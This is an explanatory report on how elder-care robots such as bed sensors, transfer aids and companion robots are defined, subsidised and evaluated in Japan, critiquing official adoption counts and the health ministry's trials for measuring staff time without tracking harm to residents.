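# How public pilots of elder-care robots have been evaluated and what they missed

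## What care robots are and how they can be evaluated

A care robot is a device that senses, decides and acts to help a care worker or an older person. The term includes machines that lift people out of bed, motorised walking frames, robot pets and, in official Japanese counts, sensors that lie under a mattress. Japan has subsidised such devices since the 2010s, and European governments and the European Union have funded their own trials. Most of the devices in these programmes are sensors whose alerts a worker answers or lifting aids that a worker operates, so evidence about them is weak evidence about machines that choose their own actions towards a frail person.

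### Types of device

A monitoring device is a bed sensor, room sensor or camera that alerts staff when a resident gets up, falls or shows abnormal vital signs. It matters most at night, when staff in Japanese homes make rounds every couple of hours to prevent falls and other accidents. In some homes one person works alone from 8 p.m. to 7 a.m., according to the Government of Japan (2021). Falls account for more than half of all accidents in care facilities, and 85.5% of fall-related accidents happen with nobody assisting or watching, according to earlier research cited in *Development of Invisible Sensors and a Machine-Learning-Based Recognition System*.

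Nemuri SCAN, made by the Japanese company Paramount Bed, is a flat sensor sheet that goes under the mattress. It converts the vibrations of turning over, breathing and pulse into a voltage, which software uses to infer whether the person is asleep. Okayama City, which lends the sensor to care homes, says it can send an alert to a computer or handheld device when a resident wakes, sits up, leaves the bed, or has a large change in breathing or heart rate. However, the manufacturer's package insert, *Nemuri SCAN (NN-1520)*, forbids use where a person's life depends on the device, because it does not work as a monitor for life-threatening events such as apnoea (a stop in breathing).

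A transfer aid helps move a person between bed, chair and toilet. Care workers lift someone from a bed into a wheelchair about 40 times a day, which is a major cause of back pain, according to the Japanese research institute RIKEN (2015). RIKEN built a prototype robot for this task and ended the project in March 2015. The aids that reached the market are simpler. Workers wear some of them, such as HAL, a powered exoskeleton that senses the wearer's muscle activity and assists the movement. Others stand on the floor, such as Hug, a battery-powered machine from Fuji Corporation. *Investigating proficiency using a lift-type transfer support device for effective care* (2022) describes how Hug works. The worker slides its two soft arms under the resident's armpits from the front and presses "Stand up". The arms rotate while the main shaft sinks, which moves the chest forward horizontally and raises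 the buttocks, with the knees as the pivot. The shaft then rises and brings the resident to standing. The worker wheels the machine to its destination and presses "Sit down", which reverses the sequence.

A mobility robot helps a resident walk, stand, use the toilet or bathe. The RT.2, a motorised walker from the Japanese firm RT.Works, pushes uphill and brakes downhill while the user walks behind it. Indoor models help a person rise from a chair or bed.

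Bathing and toileting aids belong to the same group. DFree, an ultrasound sensor worn on the lower abdomen, estimates how full the bladder is so staff can take the person to the toilet in time. Other toileting aids help with clothing or seal away waste, and bathing aids carry a person over the rim of the tub into the water.

A companion robot provides conversation, entertainment or comfort. Japanese surveys call most of these "communication robots". Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, moves and makes sounds in response to touch and voices. *Robots in Assisted Living Facilities* (Trainum, Tunis and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 69 studies, and Paro was the most frequent subject, with 22.

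### The official definition

Japan's economy ministry defines a robot as an intelligent mechanical system with sensors, a control system and a drive. The ministry's slides *Development and Use of Robots in Care and Medicine* (2019) attribute this wording to a 2006 ministry report and include a picture of a humanoid as an example. Its earlier slides, *Japan's Policies on Robotic Care Devices* (2015), list cars, household appliances and aircraft under the same definition. Under this approach, a care robot is any care device with robot technology that supports an older person's independence or lightens a worker's load. Kumamoto Prefecture's *What Is a Care Robot?* gives the same three-part definition and lists a monitoring sensor among its examples.

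A bed sensor passes this test only if sending an alert counts as acting. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) describes the economy ministry's third condition as *physical* action, which a bed sensor does not perform. But the study also uses the health ministry's 2017 classification, which lists monitoring systems among its ten types of care robot.

To qualify for a subsidy under Fukuoka Prefecture's *Guidelines for the Care Technology Introduction Support Programme*, a device must sense its surroundings or its own state, analyse the information and act on the result. A monitor in a care home, for example, must notify staff that a resident has left the bed or is about to. A communication robot must recognise speech, faces or a person's presence, make a judgement from that and convey information. Neither kind of device has to touch anyone. A device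 can also qualify without meeting these three requirements if the economy ministry selected it for the ministry's own development programme.

In June 2024 the health and economy ministries replaced the term "robot technology" with "care technology" and added three priority areas: exercise training, meals and nutrition, and dementia support. Since April 2025 the list has covered nine areas and 16 kinds of device, as set out in the ministries' *Revision of the Priority Areas for the Use of Robot Technology in Care* (2024). One area, support for care work, includes software for keeping care records.

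Academic researchers often define care robots differently. Trainum and colleagues used a medical library definition that requires a mechanical device performing human functions, so they excluded smart walkers, transfer devices and sensor systems without a robotic platform. Of the 69 studies they included, 60 were about robots for social interaction or companionship. A review of "robots in care homes" and a Japanese government count of "care robots" may therefore have few devices in common.

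### Staffing, payment and the shortage of workers

Japan introduced public long-term care insurance in 2000. Local governments assess how much care each person needs, and the national government fixes the prices. Eggleston and colleagues describe two main types of home, both non-profit: special nursing homes, where most residents stay for the rest of their lives, and geriatric health facilities, which offer three to six months of rehabilitation. A home that buys a better lifting machine cannot charge residents more for it, so the decision to buy depends heavily on subsidies and on the productivity add-on that Japan introduced in 2024 for providers that use technology and report results.

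The staffing ratio, which requires homes to employ at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents, matters just as much. It counts full-time equivalents across the whole staff, not people on duty at a given moment, so one worker can end up alone at night. A robot that saves an hour of work does not by itself allow a home to employ fewer people. Staff may spend the hour on other care, rest or paperwork, and evaluators have to find out which.

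Europe has no common care system. German care insurance pays a fixed amount based on a person's needs, and residents pay part of the bill themselves. English councils pay for people of limited means, while Nordic municipalities fund most care from taxes. England sets no numerical staffing ratio for care homes. These arrangements affect what evaluators want to know. For example, *Effects of a mobility monitoring system on the cost of care*, which draws on a randomised trial in Swiss nursing homes, compares the cost of care with the reimbursement the homes received. Existing equipment also differs between countries. Floor hoists are standard in British homes, but a 2014 survey found floor or ceiling lifts in only 14.7% of Japanese facilities, and only a fifth of those used them daily. The same transfer robot could therefore seem a much bigger improvement in Japan than in Britain.

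The main argument for public spending on care robots is a shortage of workers. The health ministry's *Number of Care Workers Needed under the Ninth Care Insurance Plans*, which adds up estimates from Japan's prefectures, projects a need for 2.72 million care workers in 2040, about 570,000 more than the 2.15 million in fiscal 2022. These figures are head counts, and many care workers are part-time. A companion table from the ministry shows the need in full-time equivalents rising by 430,000, from 1.63 to 2.06 million. The ministry has revised its projection before, and the previous one, from a 2019 base, put the increase by 2040 at 690,000.

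The number of care workers, meanwhile, fell for the first time in fiscal 2023, by 29,000 to about 2.126 million, according to the health ministry. Low pay is one common explanation. Eggleston and colleagues put care workers' average hourly wage at 965 yen in 2017, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen. Another is back pain, which 14.3% of those who had left care work gave as a reason. Robots address the physical strain but don't raise wages unless a home passes its savings on to workers.

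### Four questions for an evaluation

Researchers can evaluate whether a care robot works, whether staff use it, whether it helps staff, and whether it is safe and good for residents. Each question needs its own outcome measure, the quantity that researchers record to judge success.

The study of Hug shows that a robot can be capable of a task long before staff use it routinely. Hug could lift people from the first day, but in a home that had just received it, staff used it for only 13% of transfers in the second week and 30% in the fifth. In a home with more than two years' experience, they used it for 97%. A transfer took 4.6 minutes on average in the second week, 3.0 in the fifth and 1.5 in the experienced home. The observers timed only seven, eight and 30 transfers respectively, with two or three residents in each home, so the exact values are uncertain. Still, an evaluation that ended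 after two weeks would have found the robot slow and little used. Transfer times also don't measure whether residents were bruised or frightened.

Purchases are a poor guide to whether care robots are used. In the health ministry's *Survey on Creating Better Workplaces through Higher Productivity in Care* (2026), 18.7% of the providers that had introduced transfer aids no longer used them, compared with 1.8% for monitoring devices.

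Workers' and residents' interests can also diverge. A bed sensor that lets a night worker skip a round benefits the worker by saving time, but it may also mean that no one notices a resident who is lying still and becoming ill. Measuring the time saved doesn't show whether this happens.

### Study designs

In a survey, many homes or workers answer the same questions. The results can show how common a device or an opinion is, but not whether the device caused a change that respondents report. The health ministry sent its survey to 19,606 care providers in late 2025, and 35.1% replied. Among those receiving the productivity add-on, 22.3% reported fewer near misses and accidents, but this figure is based on managers' impressions rather than accident counts.

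A before-and-after study compares the same place before and after a change, with no comparison group. It can show that falls or working hours changed, but cannot separate the device's effect from that of new staff, extra training or a winter flu outbreak. A natural experiment uses a difference that researchers did not create, such as one region subsidising robots while another did not. It can support conclusions about cause across many ordinary homes, but only if the regions do not differ in other ways that affect the result. Eggleston and colleagues take this approach, using the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidise as an instrumental variable.

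In a randomised trial, researchers assign the device to some participants at random, so they can attribute an average difference between the groups to the device. However, a small or short trial can miss rare harms, and the average does not explain why the device helped or failed. Monitoring systems change the work of a whole care home, so researchers may instead run a cluster randomised trial, in which they randomly assign entire homes. In ethnography, a researcher spends weeks or months in a home watching the work and talking to people. This can reveal why staff put a robot in a cupboard, but not how many other homes do the same.

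Few studies in this field have strong designs. Trainum and colleagues classed 59% of the 69 studies they reviewed as quasi-experimental, 30% as case studies and 10% as randomised trials. In a quasi-experimental study, researchers introduced a robot without assigning it at random. Two-thirds of the studies that reported a sample size had 25 participants or fewer. Ten studies lasted less than a week, and only 15 collected any data on staff.

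### Counting harm

An adverse event is any harm to a person during a trial, whether or not the device caused it. The definition is broad because if staff reported only the injuries they blamed on the robot, nobody could later discover a link they had overlooked. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a resident slipping from a lifting arm and landing on the bed. Japanese homes record these as *hiyari-hatto*. Recorded near misses can rise because there is more danger, because staff report more diligently, or because a sensor detects more events.

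Researchers compare rates of harm per resident-day, which is one resident living in a home for one day. A 90-day trial in a home with 80 residents covers 80 × 90 = 7,200 resident-days, so 36 falls would be a rate of 5 per 1,000 resident-days. If a serious injury normally happens once in 10,000 resident-days, the expected number during the trial would be 0.72. A device that doubled the risk would raise that to 1.44, but there would still be roughly a one-in-four chance (e^−1.44 ≈ 0.24) of seeing no serious injuries. The absence of serious injuries in one home over three months therefore doesn't rule out a substantial increase in risk.

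### Levels of autonomy

A robot's autonomy is the degree to which it operates without outside control. The best-known scale of autonomy, by Sheridan and Verplank, has ten levels. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* summarises it as ranging from a machine that does only what a human operator requires to one that makes all the decisions. A six-level scale is enough for care robots.

| Who decides | What the device does | Example |
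|---|---|---|
| A worker, after an alarm | Detects an event and sends an alert | Nemuri SCAN |
| A worker, at every step | Supplies force at the press of a button | Hug |
| A person at a remote control | Moves as the operator steers it | A robot arm on wheels, driven with a game controller |
| The user, by agreeing first | Proposes an action and waits | A robot that offers a drink and fetches it after a "yes" |
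| The user, only by objecting | Announces an action and begins it | A robot that sets off for the drink unless told to stop |
| The machine | Chooses and acts without approval | An autonomous care agent |

*Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* distinguishes robots that ask before acting from robots that announce an action and proceed unless the user objects. Asking first keeps the user aware and in control but requires more communication. Acting by default is less tiring for the user but may take over decisions that belong to them. A resident with advanced dementia may not follow the announcement or manage to object in time, so acting by default then comes close to giving the robot full autonomy.

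A single label can also hide much about how a robot is used. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, on robots in clinical care, recommends reporting separately what the robot can sense and carry out, what its software recommends, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who approves risky actions and remains accountable. Bed sensors, for example, are on the lowest level of the table, yet 40.4% of the homes using monitoring devices in the health ministry's survey had replaced regular night rounds with visits based on each resident's condition. Where the sensor supplies the information about that condition, its software partly determines who gets a visit, because workers can decide how to respond only to the alerts it sends.

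In some trials, the robot is less autonomous than it appears to participants. In *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments*, researchers used a game controller to operate Stretch, a wheeled robot with a telescoping arm, to simulate a robot that obeys spoken commands. They wanted to see how older people would react if the technology worked as expected. Such a trial can show whether people would welcome the robot's help, but not how often the robot would mishear them.

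## Japan's subsidy programme and how adoption is counted

Japan has funded the development of care robots since 2013 and their purchase since 2015, and it introduced a productivity add-on in 2024. Official adoption figures count record-keeping software and two-way radios alongside robots, so the share of care homes with "care technology" is far higher than the share with a robot.

### Development funds and purchase subsidies

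In 2013 the economy and health ministries began funding development in priority areas, initially transfer, mobility, toileting and monitoring. The economy ministry leads development, while the health ministry arranges trials in care settings. The government's 2015 Robot Strategy set goals for 2020, including a domestic market of 50 billion yen for care robots and an end to the lifting work most likely to injure carers' backs.

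Prefectures have subsidised purchases since 2015 through a fund to which the national government contributes two-thirds. In 2017 they typically paid half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen. In fiscal 2026 a provider can receive up to 1 million yen for each transfer or bathing aid and up to 300,000 yen for most other devices, according to the health ministry. The subsidy covers at least half the cost, and at least three-quarters if the provider meets further conditions, including making its staffing more efficient and promising to pass any financial gain on to workers in their wages. Homes must also set up a committee on residents' safety, the quality of care and staff workload.

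The effect of the new terms depends on the device. Providers reported an average price of about 570,000 yen for a transfer aid in 2025. The 2017 terms would have covered 100,000 yen of that, while a three-quarters subsidy covers about 430,000. A bathing aid costs 3.32 million yen on average, so the home still pays 2.32 million after the maximum grant.

Total public spending on care robots is hard to establish because the main budgets do not list them separately. In fiscal 2026 the prefectural grants come from an 8.6-billion-yen allocation that also pays for other measures to recruit and keep care workers. A separate programme, which received 22 billion yen in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget, pays for monitoring devices but also for record-keeping software, radios, Wi-Fi, management advice and cooperation between small providers. The ministry's fiscal 2026 budget for measuring the technology's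 effects, which also covers publicity and support for developers, is 320 million yen, or about 1.5% of the 22 billion.

The ministry's count of robot subsidies from the prefectural fund rose from 1,813 in fiscal 2019 to 2,930 in fiscal 2022, then fell to 316 in fiscal 2023. Its count of information technology subsidies rose from 195 to 5,075, then fell to 423. The ministry does not specify whether it is counting providers, grants or devices. The counts cover only one source of money, so the fall does not show that purchases collapsed. In the ministry's autumn 2025 survey, 31.3% of providers had introduced some technology since April 2023.

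### The productivity add-on

The productivity add-on pays either 10 or 100 units per resident per month. A unit is worth about 10 yen, so a home with 80 residents receives about 8,000 yen a month at the lower rate and 80,000 at the higher.

To receive the lower rate, a home needs at least one of three technologies: monitoring devices, radios or similar communication equipment, and record-keeping software. It can therefore qualify without any device that a resident would notice. To receive the higher rate, a home must have all three, divide work between care workers and assistants, and show an improvement after at least three months of use. For both rates, a committee must review safety, quality and workload every three months.

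Homes on either rate of the add-on send the health ministry yearly data on residents' wellbeing and on staff working hours and paid leave. Homes on the higher rate also report staff stress and a study of how workers spend their time. The required data do not include falls, injuries or any other adverse event. The ministry therefore receives regular data from thousands of homes but cannot use them to check whether residents came to more harm after a home introduced the technology.

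The health ministry's analysis of insurance claims found that 22.1% of eligible services received the lower rate in August 2025 and 2.7% received the higher rate. Among special nursing homes, 31.9% received the lower rate and 2.8% the higher. The main obstacle to the higher rate is the amount of equipment required. Of 2,445 providers on the lower rate, 61.6% said it was difficult to install monitoring devices for every resident, and 56.3% said it was difficult to provide radios for every worker.

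Workers at providers on the higher rate averaged 3.96 hours of overtime a month, compared with 4.78 hours at the lower rate and 6.80 hours in a separate survey of care work. This does not show that technology reduced overtime, because providers with less overtime may already have been better organised and so better able to meet the conditions.

A separate change to the staffing rules has a similar weakness because it relies on before-and-after data that care homes collect themselves. Based on these data, the ministry allows some private homes that use several technologies to employ 10% fewer care staff than the normal ratio requires.

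### Adoption by type of device

Eggleston and colleagues found that 26% of 857 nursing homes had at least one robot in 2017, and 14.9% had monitoring devices. *Determinants of Employing Foreign Workers and Introducing Robots at Japanese Long-term Care* (Kato, 2025) reports that 75.5% of care providers had no robots in 2019, based on a national survey with 9,102 valid replies. The main reason providers gave for not having robots was lack of money. The 2017 and 2019 figures do not form a trend, because the 2019 survey also included home-visit services, which use few of these devices.

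The most detailed figures come from the health ministry's autumn 2025 survey. The table shows adoption among 2,565 residential services, including nursing homes, group homes for people with dementia and short-stay services. The other columns cover providers of all types that had introduced the device.

| Device | Residential services that had it | Adopters that no longer used it | Average price per device (yen) |
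|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring device | 47.2% | 1.8% of 2,769 | 250,000 |
| Bathing aid | 26.2% | 2.7% of 1,499 | 3,320,000 |
| Transfer aid | 15.8% | 18.7% of 903 | 570,000 |
| Mobility robot | 4.4% | 11.8% of 262 | 520,000 |
| Communication robot | 2.9% | 18.8% of 191 | 390,000 |
| Toileting aid | 2.2% | 12.8% of 156 | 420,000 |

The adoption column, unlike the other two, leaves out an extra sample of providers that the ministry chose because they already received technology-related payments. About a third of adopters gave no price, and the averages exclude rentals.

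Monitoring devices are cheap individually, but homes buy many of them. Adopters had an average of 30 and had spent an average of 6.9 million yen on them, more than the average spent on bathing aids. Outside residential care, only 3.1% of home-visit services and 2.5% of day services had any monitoring devices.

Even the figures for a single type of device include many simple machines. In the health ministry's full report, 61.2% of providers with transfer aids had hanging hoists. Another 21.3% had assist suits, but most of these had no motor, and only 45 of the 903 providers reported a powered suit.

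Researchers use similarly broad definitions. Panasonic's *Resyone Plus* is an electric bed, half of which detaches to become a wheelchair. In *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver*, Yoshimi, Kato and colleagues (2024) note that it does not operate autonomously, but they class it as a robot because it helps people out of bed and because assist suits also count as care robots.

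### Where the 90% figure comes from

According to the health ministry, 90.5% of special nursing homes have introduced care technology (446 of the 493 that replied). A home counts if it has anything on the April 2025 list of priority technologies, a wearable device that measures temperature or blood pressure, or equipment that helps staff communicate.

The most common category is care-work support technology, which 56.4% of residential services had. In almost nine cases out of ten, it included software for keeping care records. Another 22.3% had communication equipment, which covers radios and smartphones, and about a third of these providers used business chat software. A nursing home whose staff type their notes into a computer and carry radios is therefore among the 90%, even if it has no device that monitors, lifts or talks to residents.

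The ministry sent its main questionnaire to 1,486 special nursing homes, and two-thirds did not answer. If homes with little technology were less likely to reply to a survey about it, the true share is below 90%.

In residential services, adoption of monitoring devices rose from 30.0% in fiscal 2022 to 47.2% in 2025, while adoption of care-work support technology appeared to rise from 10.2% to 56.4%. Much of the second increase seems to reflect a change in what people counted. Of the providers that remembered when they first introduced care-work support technology, 54% had done so by 2020. If the same was true of the 56.4% of residential services that reported having it in 2025, about 30% of all residential services would already have had it by 2020, three times the share recorded for 2022. This estimate is rough because the dates come from a wider group of providers. The same calculation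 for monitoring devices gives about 18% by 2020, which is consistent with a real rise to 30% and then 47%.

Local surveys have the same problem. Nagasaki Prefecture's *Survey of the Introduction of Care Technology, Fiscal 2024* (2025) found that 75.3% of 494 providers had care technology, compared with 41.3% of 717 in fiscal 2021. The count again includes software, and only about a third of the providers surveyed in 2024 replied.

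The government's goal uses the broad definition, aiming for 90% of providers to have adopted "ICT, care robots and the like" by 2029. Providers could meet this target almost entirely by buying software. The outcomes the government tracks alongside it are overtime, leave, staff turnover and staffing levels, none of which measures harm to residents.

### Devices that providers stopped using

Nearly a fifth of the providers that had introduced transfer aids or communication robots had stopped using them. Providers most often gave up these devices, and toileting aids, because the equipment had not had the expected effect. They most often gave up monitoring devices, bathing aids and mobility robots because the resident who needed the device was no longer there. A home can easily reassign a bed sensor, but a walking aid may suit only a few residents.

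These figures probably understate how much equipment stands idle, because a provider that used only one of its five machines would still report using the device. Among users of monitoring devices, 14.0% had left some of their units unused in the previous week. Earlier research cited by Yoshimi and colleagues applied a stricter test than any use at all, and found that about half of facilities with robotic equipment did not seem to use it effectively.

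Only 126 providers answered the questions on how they used transfer and mobility aids, although 720 still used transfer aids. Of the 126, 81.7% used them almost every day. Four in five said that one worker could now help a resident move, which saves labour but leaves no second worker to help if something goes wrong. Reservations about going from two workers to one were reported by 15.1%, and 31.7% found that fitting the equipment took too long.

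Only 6.9% of adopters of transfer aids, 1.2% of adopters of monitoring devices and 11.5% of adopters of communication robots noticed none of the benefits they had hoped for. However, only 44.9% of those with transfer aids and 56.9% of those with monitoring devices kept track of the effects, so many of the favourable answers are based on impressions.

The wording of the question also matters. When the ministry asked providers which goals their monitoring devices had helped to achieve, 73.9% chose preventing near misses and accidents. Only 22.3% of add-on recipients reported fewer near misses and accidents when asked what had changed, although the two groups differ.

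### Why providers hold back

Among the 1,292 providers with none of the listed technologies, 67.9% said the purchase cost was a burden and 48.8% cited running costs. More than a third mentioned the training and changes to working practices that a device would require, 24.2% said they lacked data on its effects and found it difficult to decide, and 15.6% worried about the safety of residents or staff. Providers could choose several reasons.

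Cost does not fully explain the reluctance, because only 6.6% of these providers had ever applied for a subsidy. Half of those that had not applied said there was no care technology they wanted, and 22.5% did not know about the subsidies. By contrast, 69.0% of providers that had recently introduced technology had applied. Of these applicants, 53.0% received the full amount they requested, 32.9% received part of it and 6.0% were turned down.

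Subsidies reach many of the providers that buy technology, but some would have bought it anyway. When providers using monitoring devices were asked what had prompted them to introduce the technology, 40.4% mentioned a subsidy, about half mentioned a proposal from the home's managers, and a third mentioned a proposal from care workers. Only 7.3% agreed that the devices had improved their finances, so few providers can expect the investment to pay for itself.

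### Changes to night rounds

Monitoring devices have changed night work in most of the facilities that use them. Of these facilities, 40.4% had replaced regular rounds with visits based on each resident's condition, 35.8% had made rounds less frequent, and 20.8% had limited them to certain residents or areas, with some overlap between these groups. A quarter had made no changes, mostly because they judged that their residents' condition did not allow any. Only 3.3% had reduced the number of staff on duty at night.

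For residents who need checking at night, 77.6% of users still made regular rounds, usually every two or three hours. Another 20.0% had no regular rounds for these residents and went to individual rooms when, for example, a sensor gave an alert. In those homes, a missed alert could leave a resident without help until someone happened to notice, with no regular round to limit the delay.

The sensors do not always reduce the work either. One in five users said that responding to alerts made them visit residents' rooms more often, and 13.4% said the amount of information made it harder to decide whom to help first. Nearly a third doubted the accuracy of their devices. Only 35.4% checked regularly for faults, while 49.6% checked irregularly and 12.5% never checked.

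## The Japanese health ministry's own trials

Japan's health ministry has tested care technology in working care homes every year since fiscal 2020. The trials are meant to supply evidence for the next revision of care fees and staffing rules, as the ministry told its fee committee in April 2023. They mainly measure how staff spend their time. In fiscal 2025 the ministry also asked whether near misses and accidents had occurred, but did not compare their rates before and after the change, so the results cannot show whether residents became safer.

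### How the programme works

The trials have become broader. The ministry's fiscal 2022 trials had separate parts for night monitoring, wearable transfer aids, free-standing transfer aids, toileting aids and assistants who take over chores. By fiscal 2025 it was testing "productivity initiatives", in which a home might change its sensors, radios, record software and division of labour at once. Such a trial may show that the changes helped overall, but not which ones helped.

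The fiscal 2025 programme included 12 private care homes, ten facilities testing night monitoring, and nine facilities that were working towards the higher rate of the productivity add-on. It also included trials in home-visit and day services. Mitsubishi Research Institute, a consultancy, acted as secretariat, and a committee of 13 reviewed the plans and results. According to the health ministry's report of March 2026, five of the 13 came from associations of care providers and three from professional bodies. None was listed as coming from an organisation of residents or families.

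The secretariat first approached homes that had registered as test sites with the Techno-Aid Association, a foundation for assistive technology, or had taken part in earlier years. It chose among the interested homes by type of service, existing equipment and the problem they wanted to solve. If places remained, it asked industry associations and robot manufacturers to suggest other homes. For the private-home trial, it looked for homes that already met the conditions for the higher add-on or were otherwise actively working to improve productivity. Two groups, ALSOK and Charm Care, ran seven of the 12 homes it selected. The programme paid to rent any new equipment.

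Homes chosen in this way probably have keener managers and better-prepared staff than most, so their results are closer to a typical home's best case than to its likely outcome.

### The relaxed staffing ratio

The private-home trial tested the rule that lets some private homes employ 10% fewer care staff. Since the 2024 fee revision, qualifying homes have been able to apply for a resident-to-staff ratio of 3:0.9 instead of 3:1. A home with 90 residents normally needs 30 full-time care workers and nurses, but under the relaxed rule it needs 27. If a full-time post is 40 hours a week, the three fewer posts remove 120 hours, so the home could have one person fewer on duty for about 17 hours of every day.

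To test care with a tenth fewer staff, each home took some workers off the care rota for part of the time and had them stand by or do jobs such as cleaning and laundry. The ministry treated them as "assistants" and left this time out of the staffing ratio. For safety, they could still step in when urgent care was needed, for example when several residents called at once. A home that actually employed 27 people instead of 30 would not have this reserve unless it also hired assistants.

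Most of the homes never came close to the relaxed ratio. Counting the assistants, all 12 had at least one worker for every three residents at the end of the trial. Without them, only two homes exceeded 3:1, at 3.36:1 and 3.34:1. Four homes had more staff per resident at the end than at the start, although one of the ministry's hypotheses was that homes could operate below the normal ratio. The trial therefore provides evidence on the relaxed ratio from two homes, both of which also had assistants.

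### What the 12 homes measured

Each home took measurements in three rounds of five weekdays: before it changed its working methods, within about a month of the change, and two to three months after it. The first round took place between June and August 2025 and the last between November 2025 and January 2026. The trials had no comparison group.

Care workers recorded their activities minute by minute in 15 categories, on paper or in an app, and completed an 18-item stress questionnaire. Staff asked residents about their wellbeing and answered for those who could not reply. Where possible, the same worker questioned the same resident each time. The ministry included only the 181 workers and 548 residents with responses from all three rounds. Workers who left during the trial, perhaps because they disliked the new arrangements, are missing from the stress results.

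| Measure | Before | Within about a month | After two to three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct care, minutes per eight-hour shift | 227.0 | 246.9 | 252.3 |
| Rounds and walking between tasks, minutes | 20.3 | 19.9 | 18.2 |
| Records and communication, minutes | 39.9 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| Other indirect work, minutes | 105.7 | 78.7 | 75.3 |
| Workers with low stress | 47% | 50% | 54% |
| Residents in the highest wellbeing band | 31% | 17% | 20% |
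| Residents in the lowest wellbeing band | 5% | 7% | 11% |

As the ministry had predicted, direct care took up a larger share of working time, rising by 25 minutes per shift. Part of this increase arose because the ministry counted the assistants' direct care in the two later rounds but excluded everything else they did.

Suppose ten workers each spend 227 minutes of a shift on direct care. If one of them switches to doing only chores and drops out of the calculation, while the other nine provide the same total of 2,270 minutes, the average rises to 252 minutes, almost exactly what the ministry found, but residents receive no more care than before. In the nine homes with figures, the excluded time was 0 to 13% of staffing, and less than 6% in seven of them. The exclusion therefore probably explains some but not all of the increase.

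The other categories of work also suggest that technology was not the main cause. If sensors and software had freed the time, rounds and record-keeping should have taken less of it, but time spent on rounds fell by only two minutes and time spent on record-keeping rose by one. Almost the entire saving was in "other indirect work", the kind that homes had handed to the assistants. Eleven of the 12 homes already had monitoring devices before the trial's first round, so the trial could not measure the effect of introducing them there.

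Time records also have errors. One home said its staff filled in their sheets afterwards because they could not carry them around. Another could not decide whether looking at a monitor counted as a round or as using a device. A third suspected that it overstated direct care in the first set of records, before its staff learned to separate the two kinds of work.

### Effects on staff and residents

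The share of workers with low stress rose by seven percentage points, while the number in the highest stress band fell from 12 to 9. Overtime averaged 6.58 hours a month, down from 7.10 in the same months of the previous year. Workers' opinions of the change were less favourable. After about a month, more than a third thought their work had become less rewarding, and a similar share thought their workplace had become less lively. By the last round, these shares had fallen to about a quarter, roughly matching the share who saw an improvement. By then, 72% were at least somewhat satisfied with the initiative overall, up from 63%.

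Some homes reported clear gains. A Charm Care home in Osaka said that total overtime had fallen by 100 to 200 hours a month and that staff could care for residents without rushing. Another in Tokyo saved about an hour and a half of work a day by replacing a fixed medicine station with a mobile one, a change that needed no robot.

Residents' wellbeing declined. Staff measured it with the WHO-5, which has five questions about the previous two weeks and a maximum score of 25. The number of residents scoring 20 or more fell from 169 to 108, and the number scoring six or less rose from 30 to 58. The share in the highest band for everyday abilities such as eating and walking also fell by about four percentage points. The ministry had hypothesized that indicators for residents would not get worse. In its commentary, it points out the improvement in staff stress but presents the wellbeing figures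 without comment.

These figures do not show that the reorganisation harmed residents. More than half of the residents were aged 90 or over, and people of that age often decline within five months. The season may also have affected the results, since the first round was in summer and the last mostly in early winter. One home thought that its staff had judged residents differently in different rounds, and another said that it had been unable to offer enough recreation. Only a comparison group could separate these explanations or show whether staff stress would have fallen without the trial.

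After the trial ended, three of the 12 homes said they were preparing to apply for the relaxed ratio. Four were not considering it, and one said it would be difficult because it could not reduce its number of nurses and the whole burden would fall on care workers. A home in Hyogo had already gone back to its old rota because it lacked staff.

### Night monitoring

The night trial took place in two special nursing homes, three geriatric health facilities and five group homes for people with dementia. The ministry wanted to find out whether monitoring every bed would allow each night worker to look after more residents. In the group homes, it also wanted to know whether workers could take an uninterrupted break.

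The two special nursing homes already had sensors for every bed but used only some of them for the first measurement, so the "before" stage was partly artificial. The before-and-after result for the three health facilities comes from only one of them, because the other two took measurements only once. The ministry lists that facility as having full sensor coverage both before and after, and the change it made was introducing radios.

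| Type of facility | Direct care per ten-hour night, before → after | Rounds, before → after | Time records, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special nursing homes | 258 → 166 minutes | 33 → 23 minutes | 14 → 13 |
| Health facility | 232 → 162 minutes | 11 → 12 minutes | 5 → 7 |
| Dementia group homes | 164 → 108 minutes | 37 → 32 minutes | 41 → 44 |

The ministry reports the combined decrease in time spent on direct care and rounds as its result: 102 minutes in the special nursing homes, 69 in the health facility and 60 in the group homes. But in all three cases, at least nine-tenths of the decrease was in direct care. In the special nursing homes, time spent helping residents with toileting fell from 158 to 110 minutes. The ministry counted a decrease in direct care at night as a success, although it had counted an increase as a success in the private homes.

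Less care at night can be good for residents. Staff in these facilities said that frequent visits used to wake people, and a sensor can let staff skip unnecessary checks on sleeping residents. But the decrease could also mean that some residents lay in wet pads for longer, and time records do not distinguish between these explanations. The ministry also recorded the purpose of every visit to a resident's room, over about 800 resident-nights in each round. Staff in the health facilities could not clearly explain the pattern of visits, but suggested that they had made more regular rounds because many residents were getting out of bed during the survey.

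The clearest benefit was in the group homes. The share of night workers who had an unbroken break of at least 60 minutes rose from 41% to 62%, and the median break lengthened from 48 to 68 minutes. During the break, a colleague in another unit watched the sensors and called by radio if something happened. The longer breaks follow directly from this arrangement, so the lack of a comparison group matters less. However, the colleague had to cover two units at once, and one of the homes kept another person in the corridor in case of an accident.

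### From care time to staffing levels

The ministry uses the time records to estimate how many residents a night worker could look after. In one special nursing home with 40 residents in the trial area, the time spent on direct care, rounds and using the monitors fell from 304.3 minutes before the change to 185.7 after it, or from 7.6 minutes per resident to 4.6. The ministry divides the earlier time by the later one and concludes that the worker could handle 1.64 times as many residents, or 65.5 instead of 40.

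The calculation treats every minute no longer spent on residents as spare capacity. It does not measure whether residents received the care they needed, so a home that neglected its residents would appear more productive. For six homes, where one worker covered a larger area with a second on call, the ministry used a different formula that includes the second worker's time but also does not measure whether residents' needs were met.

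These estimates bear on staffing rules. A reduction from 2 night workers to 1.6 requires each worker to cover 1.25 times as many residents. By fiscal 2024 the ministry had results from eight special nursing homes, averaging 1.267, and it considered the requirement met. Four of the eight were below 1.25, and one was at 0.75, meaning care took longer after the change. Adding the two homes from fiscal 2025 raised the average to 1.32. The 1.267 average is weak support for a national rule because it is close to the threshold and comes from only eight homes, all volunteers.

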